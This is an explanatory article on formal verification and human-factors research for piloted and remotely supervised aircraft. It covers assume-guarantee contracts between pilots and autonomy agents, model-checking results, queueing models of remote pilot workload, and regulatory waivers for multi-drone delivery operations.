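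The researchers described the team in AADL, the Architecture Analysis and Design Language, which records the parts of a system and the data that passes between them. Their model has components for the pilot, the agent, each position sensor, and the landing gear sensor that detects when the aircraft is on the ground and can no longer abort its landing. AADL can't prove anything by itself, but an extension called AGREE, the Assume Guarantee Reasoning Environment, lets engineers attach a contract to each component and check what the contracts imply together.

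An assume-guarantee contract has two parts, an assumption about what the component receives and a guarantee about what it does. The component has to keep the guarantee only as long as the assumption holds. Suppose, in an invented example, that the aircraft must stop using a faulty sensor within 10 seconds of an alert. The pilot's contract assumes that the display shows the alert at once, and guarantees an acknowledgement within 5 seconds. The agent's contract assumes that the acknowledgement arrives within those 5 seconds, and guarantees that the agent switches sensors within 3 seconds of receiving it. Then

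t_switch ≤ t_alert + 5 + 3 = t_alert + 8

and the 10-second deadline holds with 2 seconds to spare.

Engineers can rewrite the agent's code without invalidating the proof about the team, as long as the new version satisfies the same contract. They can also check each component separately, which matters because the whole system quickly has too many states to search at once.

If the pilot takes 8 seconds to acknowledge, the proof no longer applies. The agent might switch in 1 second and still meet the deadline, or take its full 3 seconds and miss it by 1 second. It might also do nothing, because its guarantee covers only acknowledgements that arrive in time. A pilot who takes 6 seconds would probably cause no harm, but showing this would require writing a new contract and proving the deadline again.

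### What AGREE proved about the team

AGREE proved nine properties of the pilot and agent together. Three of them state that GPS, the lidar and the inertial unit can each never be the only reliable sensor. This follows directly from the definition of a reliable sensor, which requires another sensor to agree with it. A weakness of this definition is that two sensors with the same error would both count as reliable, and the agent would reject the correct one.

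AGREE proved the most substantial property, that an aircraft can still be using a sensor the agent has found unreliable only if the pilot disagreed with the agent, the sensor became unreliable in the current time step, or no reliable sensor was available in the previous step.

The proof depends on a contract in which the pilot answers "agree" or "disagree" exactly one step after each alert, and never without one. Bhattacharyya and colleagues put the pilot's "requirements" in quotation marks because nobody can impose requirements on a person as they can on software. The cockpit display can enforce some of them, for instance by greying out the button for aborting a landing when the aircraft is not landing, but it cannot make a pilot answer an alert.

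### What nuXmv proved about the agent

The AGREE analysis assumed that the agent satisfies its contract. To check this, the researchers wrote a program that translates the agent's Soar rules into the input language of nuXmv, a model checker. They ran 24 queries on the sensor scenario and 26 on the aborted landing, each covering up to 140 execution steps. Some queries tested whether the agent could reach a given state, and others tested whether a limit always held, such as a throttle setting of at most 100 percent. The central result was that the agent does not change sensors until one is faulty and the pilot agrees.

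At first nuXmv also tried physically impossible inputs and found counterexamples such as an aircraft at full throttle that never left the ground. The researchers removed these by adding a description of the AW609's behaviour taken from X-Plane. The same description removed a counterexample in which the sensors failed and recovered before the agent had diagnosed the fault. Excluding that case seems less safe, because a GPS signal among tall buildings may well drop out briefly and return.

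Verification and simulation together revealed nine errors. Five were in the agent's design, two in the translator, one in the agent's contract and one in the pilot's. The agent had one rule for throttle settings below 0.9 and another for settings above 0.9, but none for exactly 0.9, so the throttle could exceed its maximum. The agent also missed the pilot's answer to a sensor alert because a separate program was handling it.

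A translation error was more worrying because it led nuXmv to prove properties that should have failed. The translator had given a variable the wrong type. The researchers became suspicious because the proofs succeeded immediately. Engineers who rely on such a chain of tools should therefore also test it with false statements to check that it rejects them.

The two sets of proofs also do not quite match. The contract required the agent to check that a replacement sensor was reliable before recommending it, but the agent did not. It also had no "recommended sensor", which appears repeatedly in the contracts, because the researchers had designed the agent and the team model in parallel. They therefore translated the intent of each requirement into the closest property that nuXmv could test. The proof about the team is valid for an agent that meets its contract, but this agent did not fully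 meet it. The researchers proposed building future agents directly from the contracts, which would remove the mismatch.

### A rational agent in place of the pilot

An earlier project at the University of Liverpool and the Daresbury Laboratory gave the pilot's decisions to software, so it did not have to model a pilot. In *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation* (2014), Webster, Cameron and colleagues built a simulated uncrewed aircraft and put a "rational agent" in charge of it. A remote pilot sets the agent's goals and can take over at any time, but the model includes neither the pilot nor the takeover.

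A rational agent stores data under three headings: beliefs, such as the current altitude, goals, such as completing the mission, and intentions, the actions it has selected. The names are metaphors. Their practical advantage is that engineers can read the reason for each decision in the program, and can write requirements in the same terms. Webster and colleagues formalised 23 properties from the British Rules of the Air and from interviews with experts about good airmanship. One of them reads

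always (B(intruder) ⇒ eventually B(emergency avoid))

where B means that the agent holds the belief. Whenever the agent has recorded an aircraft on a collision course, it must at some point switch to its avoidance mode.

The same formula represents three rules: to turn right when meeting another aircraft head-on, to take all possible measures to avoid a collision, and not to fly dangerously close to other aircraft. This works only because the researchers assume the detector reports every intruder and the route planner then produces a safe right turn. The formula also sets no deadline for switching modes, so an agent that switched after a collision would still satisfy it.

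Webster and colleagues added positions and speeds to the model so they could check a numerical rule. Using Agent JPF, a model checker that runs the agent's actual program, they proved that the aircraft would stay at least 500 feet from a single intruder approaching head-on. The proof covered detector ranges from 16,700 to 20,000 feet in steps of one metre.

The researchers then flew the same encounter in a detailed flight simulator. The aircraft passed 820 feet apart, compared with 1,129 feet in the model, which had let the aircraft change heading instantly. When they added the simulator's turn rate of 0.83 degrees per second, the model's distance fell to 929 feet, and the proof still succeeded. The model still overstates the separation by 109 feet, which is an error on the unsafe side, but 820 feet leaves enough margin to accept the result for this one encounter.

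Model checking in turn found an error that the simulated flights had missed. The agent requested its fuel level at three points in a mission but deleted the old value at only two. It could therefore hold two fuel levels at once and approve a route that needed more fuel than the aircraft had. The simulated aircraft had always carried plenty of fuel, so the error had no effect in those flights. Agent JPF found the error in under six minutes and took two hours to confirm that the corrected program no longer contained the error.

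This approach needs far fewer assumptions about people than the air taxi project does. But its model includes no pilot who could contradict the agent when it acts on a wrong sensor reading. The remote pilot's override is supposed to protect against such errors, but the proofs do not cover it.

### When software sits between the pilot and the rotors

In most electric air taxis now under development, the pilot will request a motion, such as a rate of climb or turn, and software will set the rotors to produce it. *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines* (2025), a NASA paper by Neogi, Graydon and colleagues on the safety of such aircraft, calls this indirect flight control and reports that all current designs use it. If the software that controls the rotors of an eight-rotor aircraft fails completely, it is unclear what the pilot could do. If the pilot could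 do nothing, even an alert pilot could not fulfill a contract that required saving the aircraft.

Aircraft manufacturers already make assumptions of this kind, though not in mathematical form. For each possible failure, their hazard analysis must describe how the crew is likely to respond. For conventional cockpits, manufacturers can draw on decades of experience. Even so, after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, regulators asked the standards body SAE to re-examine how such analyses treat the crew. Neogi and colleagues note that the industry still has no well-established guide to checking descriptions of the crew's response.

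They would let an analysis rely on the pilot only if the pilot has enough time to respond, knows the state of the aircraft and still has the skill to act. Automation can undermine all three conditions. For example, one proposal for air taxis is a hover mode that engages automatically below a certain speed. The pilot, who remains responsible, then has to keep watching the displays.

To find dangers that nobody has modeled, researchers at MIT have extended an existing hazard analysis method to search for unsafe combinations of commands from several controllers. The extended method looks for gaps, overlaps and failed transfers of authority. In the example of the blocked landing pad, a gap would arise if the pilot waited for the agent to propose a new site while the agent waited for the pilot to abort the landing. Neither would have done anything wrong on its own, so analyzing them one at a time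 could miss the problem. The search does not prove that an aircraft is safe, but the people who write the contracts can use it to find what they have left out.

### Pilots who do not keep the contract

The main objection to proofs about a human-machine team is that people do not keep the contracts the proofs assume. They answer late when they are busy, which is when an alert is most likely to matter. In 2026, AI made machine-checked proofs of software much cheaper, as Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) showed with proofs about 123 software libraries, but this does not make the assumptions about people any more accurate.

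In a later stage of the air taxi project, Ganeriwala, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, modelled pilot error using AMASE, a tool that adds faults to an AGREE model. When they modelled a pilot who does not answer a sensor alert, two of the team's requirements failed: the requirement that the pilot answers, and the rule about when the aircraft may keep using an unreliable sensor. AMASE produced a two-step counterexample. In the first step, the agent finds the sensor unreliable and a good replacement is available, but the pilot does not answer. In the second, the aircraft is still using the unreliable sensor.

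The new version of the agent switches sensors by itself if the pilot does not answer within 5 seconds and the error is in the range the designers consider safety-critical. A similar timer would fix the invented contract. If the agent stopped waiting after 6 seconds and switched within 3 more, the aircraft would meet its 10-second deadline whatever the pilot did.

But the timer does not seem to cover the counterexample that AMASE found, in which the sensor's error was at the two intermediate levels below the critical range. It also lets the new agent switch if the pilot does not respond, whereas the 2021 agent never switched without the pilot's agreement. This is sensible if the pilot is incapacitated, but questionable if the pilot is looking out of the window to work out which sensor is right.

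A pilot's failure to answer is also the easiest error to model. A pilot who presses "agree" at every alert without reading it still satisfies the contract. Both of the helicopter instructor's mistaken assurances before the Washington collision would also have satisfied a contract that required only a timely answer.

### Probabilities in place of promises

Feng, Wiltsche, Humphrey and Topcu dropped the assumption that a person always behaves as required. They studied a drone that monitors a road network, and *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes an early version of this work. The software does most of the flying, while the operator steers the camera, interprets its images and can influence the route. The model of the operator is probabilistic and depends on skill, workload and fatigue. The researchers combined it with a model of the drone to form a Markov decision process,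 the type of model that underlies ACAS X, and calculated the best flight plan for an imperfect operator.

The result is a probability of success, not a guarantee, and it is only as accurate as the probabilities used to calculate it. For simplicity, the model makes high and low workload equally likely. If a pilot answered 98 percent of alerts in time under low workload and 80 percent under high workload, the average would be 89 percent. But faults add to the pilot's workload, and if alerts came mostly at busy moments, the true figure would be closer to 80 percent. Designers therefore need to know how often alerts coincide with high workload, as well as the average workload and alert rate.

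Other models restrict when a person can take control. In the model from *Pareto efficiency in synthesizing shared autonomy policies with temporal logic constraints* (2014), an operator can do so only in certain mental states, such as when they are attentive and not busy with another task. This would help represent an air taxi pilot who has been idle for twenty minutes and cannot take over at once.

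Researchers can also derive the model from a person's actual behaviour. In *Synthesis of Shared Control Protocols with Provable Safety and Performance Guarantees* (2016), a participant steered through a simulated grid with obstacles. The strategy inferred from these runs had a 0.546 probability of success, too low for the specification. The software blended its own commands with the participant's, giving the participant less weight wherever their strategy was likely to lead to a crash. This raised the probability of success to 0.747. *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) describes a simulated drone mission in which the human strategy broke the specification with a probability of 0.496. The software repaired the strategy with a maximum deviation of 0.038 from the original, so small corrections can be enough.

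These guarantees apply to the strategy in the model. A person who notices the software correcting them may start to steer differently, and the calculation would then no longer describe their behavior.

### Checking the assumptions in flight and in the simulator

Software can check some of a proof's assumptions during the flight. If the proof assumes that the pilot responds to each alert within 5 seconds, a timer can detect a late response immediately, and the aircraft can switch to a fallback that has its own proof. Delays are easy to measure, but a pilot's misunderstanding of an alert is much harder to detect from inside the cockpit.

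Monitoring also takes time and information, whoever does it. Neogi and colleagues describe a Pennsylvania State University simulation of a day of drone deliveries, with five aircraft, 60 flights and one degraded battery. None of the monitoring arrangements detected the fault perfectly. When the simulated team members were busy, they put monitoring off until it was too late to be useful. Skipped checks are hard to correct in practice because they have no visible consequence while everything is working.

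The remaining approach is to measure how quickly pilots respond. The 5-second deadline in a contract should come from experiments in which pilots receive alerts during demanding flights, just as Webster and colleagues took their turn rate from a flight simulator. By the 3/n rule, 300 alerts without a late answer would show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about 1 percent of answers are late under those conditions. That is useful for designing a display but far too weak to support a deadline on which lives depend, so the fallback for such a deadline has to work without the pilot.

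The air taxi project had not yet collected such data. When its researchers taught the agent which sensor errors a pilot wants to hear about, a script supplied the pilot's answers. Davis summarizes the project in *A Framework for Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* and reports that the team proved every requirement again for the learning version. But the contracts do not describe how the agent learns, so the proofs do not establish that it will learn what a real pilot wants.

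Real pilots also save aircraft by improvising. Neogi and colleagues cite an FAA study of major incidents in which pilots averted a possible catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions played a part in 55 percent of them, and in more than 45 percent of those cases the crew had no checklist or procedure for the malfunction. The pilot in the air taxi model can answer an alert, abort a landing and choose a new site, but cannot improvise. A designer who took that model as a complete description of the job might remove controls that the pilot would need in an unforeseen emergency.

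## One remote pilot supervising several aircraft

The pilot in the air taxi study was responsible for only one aircraft. Many companies want to fly aircraft with no pilot on board and have each person on the ground supervise several. A conventional airliner needs two pilots for every flight, and the industry expects demand for pilots to keep growing. In an m:N operation, m remote pilots together supervise N aircraft. The simplest case, 1:N, has one remote pilot.

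Figures for how many aircraft one remote pilot can supervise differ by a factor of ten. Pilots in a NASA experiment said that three aircraft was about the most they could comfortably manage, while the delivery company Wing reports that it is approved to fly 32 drones per pilot. Most of the difference comes from how often each aircraft needs human attention.

### The fan-out formula

Research on supervising robots provides a simple first estimate. The neglect time, NT, is how long the remote pilot can leave an aircraft alone. The interaction time, IT, is how long the pilot then spends on it. The number of aircraft that one person can supervise, known as the fan-out, is

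N = NT/IT + 1

The fraction is the number of other aircraft the pilot can handle while the first one flies by itself, and the 1 adds the first aircraft. With a neglect time of 90 seconds and an interaction time of 20 seconds, the fan-out is 5.5, or five aircraft in practice.

Suppose the pilot also waits 15 seconds in each interaction for a controller to answer on a busy frequency. Each interaction then takes 35 seconds, and this delay alone lowers the fan-out to about 3.6. A designer can raise the fan-out again by lengthening the neglect time, for instance by letting the pilot assign whole tasks instead of single turns.

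The formula assumes that a pilot's tenth interaction is no harder than the first. But *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026), a paper on directing groups of drones in plain language, summarises earlier research finding that workload rises and situational awareness declines as teams grow. The formula also assumes that aircraft need attention one at a time. In real traffic, two will sometimes need it at once, and one will have to wait.

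### A queue of radio calls

Queueing theory calculates how long such waits last. Suppose each aircraft needs a 15-second reply from the remote pilot every 120 seconds on average. With N aircraft, requests arrive at a rate λ = N/120 per second, and the pilot can answer them at a rate μ = 1/15 per second. In the standard model, the mean time before the pilot gets to a request is

W_q = λ / (μ(μ − λ))

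| Aircraft | Share of time the pilot is busy | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 15 seconds |
| 5 | 62.5% | 25 seconds |
| 6 | 75% | 45 seconds |
| 7 | 87.5% | 105 seconds |
| 8 | 100% | Grows without limit |

Going from four aircraft to six increases the work by half but triples the wait. For the same figures, the fan-out formula gives eight aircraft (105/15 + 1), the number at which the queue becomes unmanageable. A pilot could handle eight only if no two made a request at the same time.

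The standard model, called M/M/1, assumes that requests arrive at random and independently of each other, and that one person answers them one at a time. It also assumes that reply lengths vary at random, with many short replies and a few very long ones, and that the queue can grow to any length. Independence is the most doubtful of these assumptions for aircraft, because a thunderstorm or a closed runway makes several aircraft need attention at once. Waits are then longer than the formula predicts. The assumption about reply lengths makes the predicted waits too long. If every reply took exactly 15 seconds, the mean wait would halve, to 7.5 seconds with four aircraft and 22.5 seconds with six.

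*A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations*, a 2025 NASA paper by Saephan and Sadler, applies this model to radio calls between remote pilots and controllers. The data came from a 2022 simulator experiment in which 12 licensed pilots supervised either four or twelve air taxis between San Jose and San Francisco. A northbound flight required seven calls to four control towers, for example to request permission to enter the next tower's airspace. Pilots supervising twelve aircraft rated their workload near the top of the scale. Pilots commonly used the wrong call sign or spoke on the wrong frequency, even with four aircraft.

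The researchers timed 1,075 of these exchanges, which lasted 14.6 seconds on average with four aircraft and 13.6 seconds with twelve. They then simulated 1,000 half-hour periods of traffic for each number of aircraft from four to twelve to find how often calls would be due, and used the queueing formula to calculate the waiting times.

| Aircraft | Share of time on the radio | Mean wait | Average longest queue in half an hour |
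|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28% | 6 seconds | 1.4 calls |
| 6 | 42% | 10 seconds | 2.1 calls |
| 8 | 55% | 17 seconds | 2.9 calls |
| 10 | 68% | 30 seconds | 3.9 calls |
| 12 | 80% | 56 seconds | 5.3 calls |

If an aircraft flying at 100 knots has its call delayed by 56 seconds, it gets about 1.6 nautical miles closer to airspace it has no permission to enter. In one of the simulated half-hours with twelve aircraft, the pilot would have had to talk continuously for eleven and a half minutes.

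Earlier studies found that people supervising several aircraft perform worse when they are busy less than 40 percent or more than 70 percent of the time. By that standard, six to ten aircraft would be acceptable. Saephan and Sadler are unsure that the range applies to m:N operations, and ten also looks too high because the model includes only radio calls, not the time needed to switch between aircraft. A pilot on the radio 68 percent of the time has less than a third left for weather, other traffic and faults. Because the model leaves out this other work, a pilot with four aircraft is not necessarily underemployed.

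The calculated waits are probably longer than radio calls alone would cause, because the real calls varied much less in length than those in the model. Correcting for the measured variation would reduce the wait with twelve aircraft from 56 seconds to about 32. The wait would still grow much faster than the number of aircraft.

### Experiments with a handful of aircraft

NASA tested how having to keep several aircraft clear of other traffic at once affects safety and a remote pilot's other work. Monk, Rorie and colleagues describe the study in *A Detect and Avoid System in the Context of Multiple-Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, which gives the number of military drone pilots who took part as 16 in the summary and 15 in the method section. Each pilot flew three 40-minute scenarios in simulated airspace near Oakland, one with a single drone, one with three and one with five. The drones were large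 and modelled on the MQ-9 Reaper. The pilots sent them to circle over targets for four or five minutes each, carried out two urgent camera tasks, and coordinated their manoeuvres with a retired controller.

Six times per scenario, another aircraft came into conflict with one of the drones. The detect and avoid system sounded an alert and showed which headings and altitudes were safe, but the pilot chose the manoeuvre. The traffic display covered only the selected drone, so if the alert concerned a different one, the pilot had to switch to it first.

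| | 1 drone | 3 drones | 5 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts in which the drone came too close | 0 of 86 | 1 of 90 | 2 of 89 |
| Mean response time to an alert | 12.1 seconds | 15.0 seconds | 15.2 seconds |
| Mean time off course after avoiding traffic | 46 seconds | 60 seconds | 70 seconds |
| Mean unnecessary time over a target | 16 seconds | 76 seconds | 214 seconds |
| Targets completed per scenario | 2.9 | 9.3 | 12.7 |

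The pilots kept the required distance in 99 percent of the conflicts. Only one of the three failures came from a slow response; in the other two, the pilot turned back to the original course too soon. Monk and colleagues concluded that the system worked remarkably well with several aircraft. The averages support that conclusion, but the numbers are too small to compare the conditions. With one drone, there were no failures in 86 conflicts, which by the 3/n rule shows only that the failure rate is below about 3.5 percent.

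When only one drone was in conflict, the number of drones a pilot supervised made no significant difference to the response time. When two were in conflict at once, pilots dealt with the one they had selected first and took about 30 seconds to respond to the other, twice as long as when only one drone was in conflict. Some did not notice the second conflict until the system issued a more urgent alert. This supports the proposal by Sakakeeny and colleagues to hand authority to software sooner when one pilot has several aircraft, at least for simultaneous conflicts.

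The pilots did worst on tasks that had no alert. They heard no sound when a drone had passed the other aircraft or had circled for long enough, and with five drones they left each one over its target more than three and a half minutes too long. They completed more targets in total with five drones than with three, but about 18 percent fewer per drone. They said three was about the most they could comfortably manage, and around 70 percent would have accepted automatic avoidance of the most urgent conflicts.

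A simulation at Oregon State University had similar results for small drones. Pilots successfully supervised four aircraft even in complex situations, but the university's *Drones for disaster response* reports that they did worse when they had to avoid other aircraft, especially when two appeared at once from distant places.

People also attribute a limit of four aircraft per supervisor to tests at NASA's Langley centre. Researchers there used ground control software called MPATH, with small drones standing in for larger aircraft (Politowicz, Unverricht and Petty, 2023). They flew five drones at the same time, but each supervisor monitored only one. They tested supervision of several aircraft in simulation, and showed operators static mock-ups of a display with ten. The operators said that monitoring ten would leave them much less attention for the rest of the ground station. The researchers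 concluded that going from four to ten would "fundamentally change the task" and probably require a new interface.

The firm limit of four aircraft comes from Virginia Stouffer, a consultant in the audience, who told the magazine Aerospace America that the researchers had clearly indicated that more than four would be problematic. The passages the magazine quotes from their paper are weaker evidence for that limit. They compare four aircraft with ten, so they don't show whether five or seven would be too many, and the evidence about ten is opinion about a still picture. Michael Politowicz, one of the researchers, doesn't expect a single number to fit every kind of operation.

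With more automation, one pilot can reroute a group of drones quickly. Sadler, Chandarana and colleagues (2022), in *A Remote, Human-in-the-Loop Evaluation of a Multiple-Drone Delivery Operation*, simulated parcel deliveries in which part of the airspace suddenly closed and several drones needed new routes at once. They varied how many drones the closure affected, whether terrain stood in the way, and whether software helped produce the new routes or the pilot drew them by hand.

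The software made rerouting faster, shortened the detours and significantly reduced the pilots' perceived workload. It did not significantly improve their success in avoiding the closed area, because they almost always avoided it when routing by hand too. Due to the COVID-19 pandemic, the pilots worked from home and spoke their commands to a researcher, who entered them. The response times therefore include time spent talking to the researcher, which would not be needed in a real control room. This makes the comparison between software and hand routing more reliable than the times themselves.

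In 2026 NASA and Wisk, a company developing a pilotless air taxi, ran a simulation that, unlike any of these tests, combined several highly automated aircraft with controllers using today's procedures. One supervisor oversaw three autonomous aircraft flying under instrument rules between Moffett Federal Airfield and San Martin Airport, south of San Francisco. The supervisor sat in Wisk's laboratory and talked directly to controllers in NASA's simulated control facility, who handled the three aircraft alongside conventional traffic. The scenarios included routine flights and emergencies. AVweb's *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft* lists the measurements, among them radio response times, task delays, situational awareness and two standard workload ratings, but gives no results that would support the designers' choice of three aircraft per supervisor.

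### Handing an aircraft to another remote pilot

Remote pilots can shorten the queue by sharing their aircraft. Suppose two pilots share eight of the aircraft from the first queueing example, and whoever is free takes the next request. Each pilot is as busy as one supervising four aircraft alone, but the mean wait falls from 15 seconds to 5 because a request waits only when both pilots are occupied. The calculation assumes that either pilot can take over any of the eight aircraft instantly, whereas real pilots first need to find out what the aircraft is doing and why.

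Wolter and Davikoff, in *Remote Pilot Handoffs in Large UAS Multi-Vehicle Operations*, asked 13 experts how one remote pilot should supervise several large cargo aircraft. Six were controllers, six were commercial or remote pilots, and one was a dispatcher, who plans and follows flights for an operator. Over eight days in 2022, they worked through 25 scenarios, including bad weather and lost control links.

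The study assumed that different remote pilots would handle an aircraft on the ground, near the airport and en route. Each pilot needs to know only one area and its traffic, but every flight involves several handovers. An airline crew today, by contrast, normally stays with the aircraft from gate to gate. Keeping one remote pilot for the whole flight would avoid most handovers, but the pilot might have to follow the weather and traffic in several distant regions, and the company would have to find flights that fit into one shift.

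The receiving pilot can read the aircraft's position, altitude and speed on a screen. Information held mainly in the first pilot's head is much easier to lose, such as a controller's advice to expect a descent in ten miles, or the aircraft's sluggish response since a fault an hour ago. The experts wanted a checklist covering past and expected clearances, anomalies and nearby traffic, along with running notes on significant events during the flight. They suggested that software fill in the checklist and the pilots verify each item. Verification is the weak point, because a busy pilot can tick off a completed list without checking it, just as the air taxi pilot can press "agree".

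The experts preferred to make planned handovers at quiet moments near the boundary between two controllers' sectors, before the first call to the next controller. The incoming pilot would look over the outgoing pilot's shoulder before taking control. Some proposed that the outgoing pilot also keep watching for a while afterwards, but this occupies two pilots with one aircraft, which reduces how many aircraft the team can fly.

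Unplanned handovers are harder because they begin when a pilot already has too much to do. *NASA Ames March meeting continues progress to integrate unmanned aircraft systems (UAS)*, by Aptima, which runs NASA's working group on multi-aircraft operations, lists take-off, landing, mechanical failures and dense airspace as occasions for them. Most experts would keep the aircraft with the problem and hand over the normal ones, which take less time to explain. They made an exception for a normal aircraft approaching a busy airport, which its pilot may do better to keep while handing over a faulty one cruising in quiet airspace.

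The pilot has to start a handover early, as the earlier queueing example shows. With six aircraft, the pilot is busy 75 percent of the time, so fitting in a one-minute briefing takes four minutes on average. During those four minutes the handover only adds work. Afterwards, the mean wait for the remaining five aircraft falls from 45 seconds to 25. Standby pilots could take aircraft at short notice, but the experts gave this idea little support because paying people to wait defeats the purpose of m:N operations. They preferred software that estimates everyone's workload and suggests a recipient, who can review the flight before accepting it.

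They could not agree on when legal responsibility should pass from one remote pilot to the other. The timing matters because US law gives final authority over an aircraft to one pilot in command. If a conflict arose during a handover, each pilot might leave the other to resolve it. The recommendations are the opinions of experienced people about an operation that does not yet exist, and the study did not measure how much information a receiving pilot misses.

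Lacher (2025) collects ideas from members of the NASA working group in the white paper *Considerations for Airspace Integration Enabling Early Multi-Aircraft (m:N) Operations*. The members regard talking to controllers by voice as a possible barrier to routine m:N flights. One idea is to change the ratio of pilots to aircraft during flight by giving an aircraft its own pilot when it needs controllers' services and returning it to shared supervision afterwards. This would save pilots only if the aircraft needed dedicated attention at different times. If five aircraft under one supervisor ran into the same line of storms, the company would suddenly need five pilots. Lacher makes no recommendation and calls for more research first. In early 2026 the group was still working towards routine multi-aircraft flights, according to DroneLife's *NASA Working Group Targets Autonomous Multi-Aircraft UAS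 Operations* (2026).

### Dozens of delivery drones

In the US, one person may not pilot more than one small drone at a time without a waiver (*GURU*, 2026). This basic rule is as strict as the one for larger aircraft, but regulators have approved much higher numbers for particular operators and places.

Wing, Alphabet's drone delivery company (unrelated to the NASA researcher of that name), says it makes thousands of home deliveries a day, according to DroneXL's *Wing* (2026). In a presentation to ICAO, Wing gave its approved ratios as 32 drones and six "nests", the sites where drones charge and take off, per pilot. The nest ratio limits how many sites one pilot has to follow, regardless of how many drones are in the air.

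Other approvals have different conditions, so their drone limits are hard to compare. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) for Wing allowed one pilot to operate up to 50 drones from May to August 2025, but only on preplanned routes inside a geofence, over areas closed to everyone not taking part. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) for Zipline allows up to 10 until July 2027. It covers two sites, requires observers to watch the surrounding airspace and prohibits paid deliveries. For industrial inspection, The Droning Company's *Percepto Gets FAA Approval to Operate Drone Fleet with One Operator* (2023) reports a waiver for up to 30 drones.

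| Operation | Aircraft per remote pilot | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Large drones, NASA detect and avoid study | 1, 3 and 5 | Simulated |
| Autonomous aircraft under instrument rules, Wisk and NASA | 3 | Simulated in 2026 |
| Zipline test flights with observers | Up to 10 | Approved until July 2027 |
| Percepto inspection drones | Up to 30 | Approved in 2023 |
| Wing deliveries | Up to 32 | Approved |
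| Wing flights over closed areas | Up to 50 | Approved for summer 2025 |

In daily use, a pilot may supervise fewer aircraft. A pilot at Flytrex, another company delivering around Dallas, monitors up to ten drones at a time, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). He steps in when necessary, and once brought a drone back when the wind picked up seconds after takeoff.

The best evidence on larger numbers of aircraft comes from a simulator evaluation that Oregon State University carried out with Wing. In *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024) had six Wing pilots supervise simulated deliveries around Dallas in two one-hour sessions. The first session averaged about 27 to 31 drones in the air, and the second averaged 76, with a maximum of 96. In each session, one crewed aircraft came near the drones, later two did, and finally the weather turned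 bad. The researchers used heart rate, breathing, eye movements, voice and muscle activity to estimate workload on a scale from 0 to 100.

They also built a computer model of the pilot's work, in which the workload of monitoring the drones follows the formula

w = a(1 + r ln n)

where a is the workload of monitoring one drone, n is the number of drones, and r = 0.5 sets how fast the workload grows. The logarithm makes each extra drone add less than the one before, because people can scan a group of similar objects quickly. Even so, the model predicted averages of 78 and 92, far above the threshold of 60 for overload. The measured workload mostly stayed in the normal range, between 20 and 59, and did not differ significantly between the smaller and larger fleets.

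Adams and colleagues overstate their results when they say these "debunk the traditional theory" that more drones make a pilot perform worse. With six participants, finding no significant difference is weak evidence that none exists. Every pilot had the larger fleet in the second session, so practice may have hidden an effect of fleet size. The researchers had also chosen conditions that they expected to matter little, and planned to vary more demanding ones later. In an earlier field study by Adams and others, which *GURU* summarises, one person supervised 100 robots of several kinds, but the measured workload repeatedly exceeded the overload threshold.

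The pilots visibly struggled only with the weather. They were supposed to pause deliveries when a new report showed strong winds or low cloud, but they often took some time to notice, and a few had still not paused when the researchers questioned them minutes later. The report was plain text, without the weather tools they normally use. As in NASA's detect and avoid study, people supervising many aircraft seem to respond well to events that catch their attention but miss less noticeable changes.

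### What the remote pilot has to do

Wing's pilots looked mostly at the display of crewed aircraft and much less at their own drones. Wing says its individual flights need no human interaction because the software plans the routes, checks the drones' condition and responds to problems. The pilot monitors the whole area and can pause the service. Pausing takes the same effort for 10 drones as for 76, so the fan-out formula, which assumes that each aircraft needs its own share of attention, hardly applies.

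An air taxi pilot in NASA's queueing study has to make a separate radio call for each aircraft at each checkpoint. These calls take up about 7 percent of the pilot's time per aircraft, so calls for fourteen aircraft would take up nearly all of it. Suppose, for illustration, that a delivery drone needs only one minute of individual attention in every 20 hours of flight. A fleet of 32 would then take up less than 3 percent of the pilot's time, under half of what a single air taxi requires for its radio calls. This is how one person could supervise 32 aircraft in one operation but struggle with five in another. Politowicz likewise said that the number depends on "What are you asking the operator to do?"

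The consequences of a failure differ as well. Wing designed its 5.3-kilogram drone to break up easily on impact. The waivers for Wing and Zipline require each drone to carry an independent system that ends the flight inside the approved area if the control system fails. An air taxi with passengers or a large cargo aircraft over a city cannot end its flight this way, so a person or an automated system has to bring it to a runway or landing pad, usually with a controller's help.

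High ratios depend on drones that can get through an emergency without their pilot. If a software fault made all 32 of a pilot's drones need help at once, and each took one minute, the last would wait 31 minutes. At Wing's cruising speed of 104 kilometres per hour, the longest delivery, 10 kilometres out and 10 back, takes about 12 minutes of flying. The pilot could not save most of the fleet one drone at a time, however alert and well trained. Judging whether such a ratio is safe therefore requires evidence that the drones land safely by themselves and seldom fail together, in addition to experiments on the pilot's workload. The proposed US drone rule would further reduce human involvement in each flight by replacing the remote pilot with a "flight coordinator".

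## Delivery drones of competing companies over Dallas

Wing and its rival Flytrex fly delivery drones over the same Dallas suburbs, in airspace where no controller keeps drones apart. A pilot with 32 drones in the air has no time to phone a competitor about every flight that might cross their paths, so the companies' computers exchange flight plans before take-off. If two plans overlap, the company that filed second has to change its own.

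Both companies follow ASTM's *Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM) UAS Service Supplier (USS) Interoperability* (F3548-21, 2021). It specifies the messages that drone operators' traffic services, the software that files and monitors flight plans, send each other. An operator can run its own service or buy one from a supplier. The standard requires a service to detect overlapping plans but deliberately does not specify how to resolve the overlaps.

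### Flight plans made of blocks

The standard calls a plan an operational intent. It consists of one or more blocks of airspace, each with the earliest time the drone may enter and the latest time it may leave. A drone surveying a field might need only one large block, while a delivery drone would normally need a chain of smaller blocks along its route.

Two plans conflict if a block from one and a block from the other share at least one point and their times overlap. Such a conflict is not the same as a predicted loss of separation, because the drones may still pass hundreds of metres apart. Drones may also meet when their plans don't conflict, if one of them leaves its blocks.

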